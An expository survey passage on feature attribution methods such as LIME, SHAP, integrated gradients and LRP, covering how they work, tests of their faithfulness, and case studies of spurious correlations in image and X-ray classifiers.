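Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any model, using only its outputs. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the outputs. Copies that are closer to the original count for more:

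$$\min_g \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists which parts are present in it, $D$ is its distance from the original input $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the copy's weight falls with distance. LIME also limits $g$ to a fixed number of parts, perhaps ten, and uses the weights of $g$ as the explanation.

If missing means zero, there are four possible copies of the toy patient: one with neither fever nor old age (score 0), one with only fever (2), one with only old age (1) and the original (6). Suppose LIME samples all four equally often, and that the original has a weight of 1, copies with one variable missing 0.5 and the copy with both missing 0.25. The best fit is then

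$$g = -1.33 + 4x_1 + 3x_2.$$

So LIME assigns 4 to fever and 3 to age. If all four copies had the same weight, it would assign 3.5 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values. As the weights fell off more steeply, the results would approach 5 and 4, the same as gradient times input. The size of the neighbourhood affects the answer, and no size is obviously right.

Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of regression produce Shapley values. With $n$ variables, a copy in which $k$ are present gets the weight

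$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

This weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $n$, which forces $g$ to match the model exactly on the original input and on the copy with everything missing. In the toy model, the two remaining copies get equal weights, and the results are 3.5 and 2.5. With many variables, Kernel SHAP runs the model on only a sample of the copies, so its results are estimates.

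On a laptop in 2016, LIME took less than three seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 altered copies of the input. For an image network, it took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that LIME could not explain, one that recognises old-fashioned photographs by their sepia tone. Removing patches doesn't change the tone of the rest, so no patch would stand out. If the model is strongly curved close to the input, no linear model will fit well, though developers can measure the fit on the sampled copies. The copies are random, so running LIME twice can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that people should not overlook this kind of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

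### The baseline sets the question

So far, the toy patient's baseline has been a young patient with no fever. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a young patient with the same high fever and a score of 2, the toy patient's score is 4 points higher. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign all 4 points to age. Fever gets 0 because it is the same in both patients.

| Method | Baseline | Fever | Age | Sum |
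|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| LIME, with the weights above | (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Fever contributes 3.5 points if the question is why the patient scores higher than a healthy young person, and 0 if the question is why the patient scores higher than a young person with the same fever. Both values are correct, but a developer who suspects that the model scores old people too high would want the second comparison. The statement that fever "contributed 3.5 points" has no definite meaning without a baseline.

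Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline may hide from the developer that a model relies on a very dark area.

In tabular data, a baseline of zero can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male has an attribution of 0 when sex is coded one way and −10 when the coding is reversed, although the predictions are identical. Using the average patient as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the average patient may be half male and half female. A common solution is to use many real patients as baselines and average the results. Developers can also choose the patients to suit their question,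 for example by comparing an elderly man only with other elderly men.

Developers also have to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the choice between a model's probability, log odds and final yes-or-no decision can change which variable ranks as most important, and even whether a contribution is positive or negative.

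These choices help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and that people should report them along with the scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may come from methods answering different questions, and some from methods being unfaithful to the model, which requires separate tests to detect.

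### When variables are correlated

Suppose half the patients in the training data are old with a high fever and the other half are young with no fever. To compute Shapley values, a developer has to decide what it means to leave out fever while keeping age.

One option is to keep the patient's age and take the fever value from a randomly chosen patient. Half the time this produces an old patient without a fever, a combination that never occurs in the data. The average score is 3 with both variables absent, 4 with only fever present and 3.5 with only age present, so fever gets 1.75 and age gets 1.25. Researchers call these results marginal Shapley values.

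The other option is to take the fever value only from patients of the same age, which gives conditional Shapley values. Every old patient in these data has a high fever, so the predicted score is already 6 once age is added. The score also reaches 6 if fever is added first, so fever and age each get a conditional Shapley value of 1.5.

Conditional values can mislead a developer about what the model computes. A model that ignored age and computed $6x_1$ would also get 1.5 for each variable on these data, whereas the marginal values would correctly be 3 for fever and 0 for age. Using real data, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten variables, and the conditional values of the seven unused variables were not zero. They also point out that if no two patients share an exact value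 for any variable, conditioning on one variable leaves only the patient in question. All the variables then get equal attributions, so adding a little noise to the data would make sex appear as important as body mass index.

Chen and colleagues consider marginal values useful for debugging because they show which of several correlated variables the model uses. They are probably the better starting point for a developer who wants to know which term to edit. However, they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic patients, and those outputs may be erratic. Conditional values are better for revealing that a model can infer something sensitive, such as race, from other variables. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but proposed assuming that the variables are independent to make the calculation easier, so developers need to check which version their software computes.

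### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have produced a different output, rather than dividing up a score. Suppose the hospital admits patients whose toy score is above 3. Lowering the patient's fever from 1 to 0.4 would bring the score down to 3, and so would lowering the age from 1 to 0.25. If distance is the sum of the changes, the counterfactual is the input with the lower fever, because that change is smaller. If distance is the sum of their squares, the closest input has both a lower fever (about 0.55) and a lower age (about 0.72).

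*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds the altered input $x'$ by minimising

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance. The search increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. This looks much like training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.

The paper tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance test score and their race. For one student with a predicted result slightly above average, it looked for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. Measured by plain squared distance, that change lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely altered the test score. Another student's grade average would have had to be negative. Grades have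 a much narrower range than test scores, so even large changes in them added little to the distance. The paper then divided each change by how much the variable typically varies and added up the absolute values. With this measure, the first student's test score dropped from 39 to 34 and the grades stayed the same.

For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed the developers that the model used race. They couldn't conclude that the model ignored race for the other students, because a counterfactual describes only one way to change the output and may leave out other variables that matter.

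For images, the closest input with a different label usually differs by tiny changes to many pixels, which people can hardly see. These adversarial perturbations show that the model is fragile, but not which part of the picture it relied on. Finding this input is also harder when developers can't compute gradients, because they have to run the model to test each guess. In *ACE*, Guerrero and Rojas (2025) propose choosing the guesses more carefully so that fewer are needed.

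### Tokens as inputs and long texts as outputs

A language model's input variables are tokens, each of which enters the network as a row of numbers called an embedding. Developers can add up the attributions of those numbers to get one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They found that it worked well even though it doesn't correspond to any word. Their explanation is that training gives unimportant words small embeddings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead represents a missing token by keeping its position in the prompt but treating the token as unknown, so that it could be anything in the vocabulary, and measures how much less likely the response becomes.

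A response may have hundreds of tokens, while attribution methods need a single number to explain. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole response,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens generated before it. This suits questions about the response as a whole. If the only problem is one wrong date, though, the prompt tokens that made all the other words likely can swamp the ones that matter. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, instead explain individual keywords such as names, years and numbers, and report accuracy 11 to 23% better than earlier methods.

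At each step, the model chooses one token from its vocabulary, so *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification to which any of the usual attribution methods can apply. But the tokens generated so far are also inputs, which complicates attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive it, most goes to "black", even though the method and the model are the same.

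When a summary contains an invented fact, most of the attribution for the false word may fall on the words just before it. A developer who concludes from this that the source document had nothing to do with the error commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In a test on 120 questions, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. To find which part of the document led to the false word, the developer has to hold the generated text fixed and attribute the word only to the document. Even then, the scores leave out any influence the document had through the words already generated.

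Completeness can fail in these models as well. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and when it did, the integrated gradients didn't add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. Holding the choice fixed made the gap much smaller. A developer who only increased the number of steps might never have found the cause.

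In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue that linear approximations miss too much of how language models generate text. They add second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with another. In the toy model, the second derivative for fever and age is 3, which is the interaction that a gradient alone can't separate out. They report that HETA outperforms existing methods across several models, partly on a benchmark they built.

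Many methods also require much more computation on long prompts. A prompt of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets of tokens, and *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) notes that current models typically accept up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It uses AttnLRP, which passes the output's score backwards through the layers instead of running the model on altered prompts. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, computes the attributions between tokens once from stored internal states and runs the model again only to balance the image against the prompt. Developers can also group tokens into larger parts, as LIME does with pixels. Ten source documents have only 1,024 subsets, which makes it practical to compute exact Shapley values, but these show which documents mattered and not which sentences within them.

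## Do explanations by inputs describe what the model computes?

An attribution method returns a score for every input variable, whether or not the scores match what the model computes. Developers can't check the scores directly, because nobody knows the correct ones for a large network. Researchers have instead looked for properties that any faithful explanation must have. For example, the explanation should change if the model changes completely, and the output should depend on the inputs that the explanation ranks highest.

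### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's saliency maps changed as they erased its training step by step. The network, Inception v3, recognises objects in photographs. They computed maps for a picture of a small bird, replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. They then worked backwards through the network in the same way until, after 17 steps, nothing it had learned was left.

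Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heat maps changed, as they should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit during the backward pass, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by the Grad-CAM heat map. If a bug had reset a network's weights after training, a developer looking at either guided method's map would have seen much the same bird as before.

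An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps without using any model. A convincing outline of a bird is therefore not evidence that a saliency map reflects what the model computes.

With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible after several steps, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately, so pixels that had counted for the bird might now count against it. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Take a linear model with four pixels, whose values are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a black baseline. With trained weights of 0.1, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the attributions are 0, 0, 0.45 and 0.24. With random weights of 0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.5, they are 0, 0, −0.36 and 0.40. A map that shows only the size of each attribution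 highlights the same two pixels both times, so a developer should plot the signs as well.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. A network can fit shuffled labels by memorising them, but it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a zero for a network trained this way on handwritten digits, as if the network had used the digit's shape to reach its answer.

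### Can a good method fail the test?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a map may stay the same when the network's weights are randomized even if the saliency method is sound. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network responds to its strokes, and the correct map for a trained network would highlight the same strokes.

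They therefore designed tasks that require the trained network to rely on a different part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For networks without this training, the maps highlighted both photographs. For the trained network, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso.

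The published evidence is mostly example pictures, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation sometimes depends on what the network has learned. This gives little help to developers whose images each contain one centred object, because the map may look the same whether or not training worked.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that returned the gradient multiplied by −1 would pass because its maps would change with the weights, even though every sign would be wrong.

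Researchers still use the test, but they differ in how they run it and what they call the property it measures. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies it to a weather-forecasting network and calls the property "sensitivity". It reserves "faithfulness" for tests that delete inputs, and notes that other papers use that word for both kinds of test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after the reset. By that measure, a map whose signs had all flipped would count as unchanged.

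### Deleting the inputs that rank highest

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their attributions, highest first, and measures how quickly the output falls. For the toy patient with a score of 6, setting fever to zero lowers the score to 1, while setting age to zero lowers it to 2. Explanations that rank fever first therefore do better on this test.

Removing pixels from an image usually means painting them a uniform colour, and a photograph full of grey pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output may drop sharply because the image is strange, even if the removed pixels were unimportant.

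*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. The network classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to recover about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points.

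Their solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), is to train new networks on images damaged in the same way as the test images. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and trained five new networks on the modified training images. If a method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than when the same number of pixels is replaced at random.

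Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than an edge filter or random removal, and usually did worse than random removal. All three had seemed to work in the ordinary deletion test. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did not help. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, beat random removal by a wide margin. Squaring discards the signs, so strongly negative pixels no longer rank last, but squaring without averaging gave only a small improvement. Hooker and colleagues did not establish the reason for the large gains.

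*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on smaller images. With integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy after retraining did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and several other methods did much better.

### What retraining leaves out

ROAR is seriously limited for debugging because it scores the new networks, not the one the developer wants to explain. Hooker and colleagues concede this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the important inputs in the dataset.

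Suppose the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues relied on the metal token, and a faithful map highlighted it. If developers removed the token from every X-ray and retrained the network, it could still recognise the hospital from many other parts of the image. Accuracy would barely fall, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 input variables, only four of which carried information about the answer. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. This ranking looked good in the ordinary deletion test, because accuracy fell quickly. In ROAR, which retrains the model after each deletion, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for the method. But their formula for the data adds shared random noise to all 16 variables, and a linear model fitted to such data will generally use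 the 12 uninformative variables to cancel it. The original model did depend on them, so the ordinary deletion test is closer to what the model computes, although ROAR is right about the data.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a method finds exactly the pixels that make up a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network can learn to recognise the hole. Random removal leaves no such shape, which may partly explain why some methods scored worse than random.

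These tests also require a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each. This took 120 rounds of training, so the comparison had to use small images. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

Measures of faithfulness can be faulty. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested three measures for explanations that use concepts rather than pixels. It started with a perfect explanation, the model itself, and then made the explanation increasingly random. The scores should have fallen as randomness increased, but only those from the paper's own proposed measure did.

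### How much the methods disagree

A developer who doesn't trust one method may try several and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods this way, using six measures of agreement. As an example, suppose two methods explain the same risk score for a defendant. One ranks the variables as age, prior offences, sex and time in jail. The other ranks them as prior offences, age, time in jail and sex. Both say that age raised the score, but they disagree on whether prior offences raised or lowered it. Looking at the top three variables for the first four measures, and at all four variables for the last two, gives:

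| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but also in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but also with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.6 |
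| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

For a neural network trained on seven variables from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for some predictions. Feature agreement, the share of the top five variables that two methods have in common, looked better, but it can't fall below 0.6 because any two lists of five out of seven variables share at least three. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

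For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on the size of the parts they scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities, so it is not evidence of unfaithfulness. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in a variable, while the other two estimate how much of the output the variable accounts for. A developer has no reason to expect the two pairs to rank the variables the same way.

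Developers still have to choose between explanation methods that disagree. Practitioners surveyed in *From Questions to Insights* (Roy, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) rated this disagreement as the most severe problem they face when using these tools. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree more. This might make the explanations less confusing, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

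Explanations can also disagree because the models themselves differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that when input variables are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of variables. Suppose fever and heart rate nearly always rise together. One training run may produce a model that uses fever, and the next an equally accurate model that uses heart rate. A stable ranking, which stays the same for both models, must be wrong about one of them. So if the top two variables swap places after a developer retrains a model, the explanation method isn't necessarily broken. The paper reports that proof-checking software has verified its theorems, though this can't show how often the assumptions hold in practice.

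### A theorem about complete attributions

Attributions are complete when they add up to the change in output from the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness does not protect against some basic mistakes.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether slightly more fever would raise or lower a patient's score. Fever is the only variable, the patient's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the score equals the fever value. In another, the score rises from 0 to 1.5 as fever increases to 0.5, then falls to 1 as fever reaches 1. Any complete method gives fever an attribution of 1 in both models, because both scores are 1 higher than at the baseline. But slightly more fever would raise the first score and lower the second.

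The theorem extends this to many variables by adding a condition called linearity. If a model adds up separate functions of its variables, each variable's attribution must depend only on that variable's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The variable must be able to take a range of values around the current one, with at least part of the baseline outside the range the developer is asking about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then, for any two behaviours a developer might want to tell apart, every rule that uses only the attributions satisfies

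$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Say the rule is meant to detect models in which more fever lowers the score. Sensitivity is its worst-case rate of detecting these models, and specificity is its worst-case rate of correctly clearing the others. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% can't have a specificity above 20%, so it does no better than someone who ignores the model and answers "lowers" 80% of the time.

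This result describes the worst case, and developers don't normally train networks to defeat integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

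The tabular results are probably more relevant to developers than the image results. The image experiments tested one pixel at a time, and developers rarely care whether a single pixel should be slightly brighter. The theorem also covers groups of variables, but the experiments did not test whether attributions are any better at identifying a whole region, such as the corner of an X-ray.

### Checking the answer with the model itself

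A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the method is meant to divide the difference between two outputs among the inputs, not to predict the effect of a small change. The attribution of 1 in the fever example is correct for that purpose. The gradient is the right tool for predicting the effect of a very small change, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for this.

A developer can also check the answer to a well-posed question by running the model. In the toy model with both fever and age, four runs are enough to confirm that fever's Shapley value is 3.5. They also show that this is the average of two separate effects, 2 and 5, which the Shapley value alone does not show.

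The reply is less convincing as a defence of how people use the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. But suppose there are two rules, and the first lowers a result by 1 when applied alone and raises it by 1 when applied after the second. The first rule's Shapley value is zero, although it changes the result in both cases.

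Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing one variable by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. With $n$ randomly chosen values, the chance of detecting the effect is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change in output (0.01), $\delta$ is the range of the variable (0.05), and $L$ limits how fast the output can change. If $L$ is 1, five queries give a chance of 92%, with no false alarms. For ten pixels that can all vary together, such as those of a small mark on an X-ray, they estimate that about 20,000 queries give a chance of over 90%. That would take 20 seconds at 1,000 queries per second. But the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and developers seldom know $L$ for a real network.

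Queries also require a guess about what to change, and an attribution map can still help with that. If the map highlights the metal token, the developer can swap in the other hospital's token and see whether the pneumonia score changes. This check is worthwhile even if the map looks clear. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that attribution methods can highlight a spurious mark that the model does not use. If the score stays the same, the token made no difference for that X-ray.

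## Do developers find faults with explanations by inputs?

Even a faithful heat map helps with debugging only if the person looking at it notices that something is wrong. Bhatt and colleagues studied deployed systems and found that the people who use explanations are mostly engineers and scientists debugging their models (cited in Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*). Developers have found faults this way in some well-known cases, but experiments with deliberately planted faults are less encouraging.

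### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

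They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The model got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of snow, and answered the questions again.

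| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The task was also easy in some ways, because the students were asked how the model worked, they could see both of its mistakes, and 12 of them had already thought of the snow.

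In a second experiment, the fault came from real data. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, relying partly on author names and message headers. It was right for 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who went by the test score would have picked the worse model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people from Mechanical Turk both models' explanations for six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each. Most of them picked the better model. The task required no knowledge of machine learning, because people could recognize that words such as author names have little to do with the subject of a post.

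### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

In the early 20th century, a horse called Hans seemed to understand questions in human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that gets the right answers from an unintended cue.

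In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault in a horse detector. They compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of the image and adds up weighted evidence. The two did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right images above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

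To see what each model relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the model. In the simplest version, each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a share of 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. When the shares reach the pixels, they add up to the original score:

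$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner of some photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed, although researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years. Test photographs carried the tag too, so relying on it improved the test score.

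Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat map because they show that the tag changes the model's answer. They were made to individual pictures, but the average heat map over all the horse photographs also showed high scores in the same corner.

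Other maps were harder to judge. The same model recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is used for. It might not matter for sorting holiday photographs, but it would matter for finding shipwrecks.

### A fault that people missed in the heat maps

Looking through heat maps one at a time takes a lot of work, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of it. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a heat map for every image of a class and groups the maps by similarity. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities indicate how many clearly separate groups there are. A person then looks at a few maps from each group instead of every map.

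SpRAy found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector model's horse photographs. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model until then. The network needs square images, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Aeroplane photographs usually have sky at the border, so their padding was usually a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They confirmed it by padding the images differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

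This is probably the best published example of an explanation method finding a fault nobody suspected. It also shows the risk of relying on ordinary heat maps, since the experts who missed the padding had designed both the method and the experiment. SpRAy compares whole heat maps, so it should work best for a fault that sits in the same place in many images, such as a corner or a border. Someone still has to look at the groups and decide which ones reflect faults.

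For a simpler check on a whole class, the same researchers divided the average positive score per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. Averages of 0.02 outside and 0.08 inside give a ratio of 0.25, and a high ratio means that the model relies heavily on the background. Developers can rank all their classes this way without looking at any maps, provided someone has drawn a box around each object. Here too, a high ratio isn't always a fault. The network's ratio was high for chairs, dining tables and sofas because these often appear in the same picture, so each helps to identify the others.

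### COVID-19 models and the marks outside the lungs

During the first year of the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data to find out what they had learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

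The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues first checked other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The Spanish X-rays were labeled positive based on laboratory tests, so some might have shown lungs that looked normal, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only the positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

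They then computed saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. As a second check, they trained generative networks to alter negative X-rays to look positive, and the reverse. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the networks learned what to change from whole collections of X-rays. The networks made the lungs more or less cloudy, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed letters and changed the borders.

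Neither method proves that the COVID-19 models relied on the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the X-ray that received the letter typical of positive images, and fell for the other. Swapping any patch of an X-ray might change the output a little, so they repeated the test with random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters had a significantly larger effect. The saliency maps had also highlighted the shoulders. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, apparently because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

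The swap with a control is a good model for other developers because it tests the suspected cause directly and takes almost no effort. DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, which is less certain. As part of their argument, they showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals, so a shortcut could go undetected in an outside test. That is a good reason not to rely on outside tests alone, but it doesn't establish how much the COVID-19 models used these features.

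DeGrave and colleagues also had reason to suspect the letters before they computed any map. Zech and colleagues had published their pneumonia study two years earlier, and the way the dataset was assembled made some kind of shortcut nearly inevitable.

### Planting faults to see whether explanations reveal them

Developers can't learn from success stories how often explanations fail, since hardly anyone publishes cases where they looked at heat maps and missed the fault. In 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted each kind of fault they had classified and tested 15 attribution methods on them.

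To plant a spurious correlation, they put every photographed bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these pictures scored 97% on backgrounds without any animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. A faithful map should therefore highlight the background. The researchers compared each method's maps with a mask that covered the whole background evenly, using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 15 methods, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, variants of SmoothGrad that square the map or take the variance, scored below 0.08.

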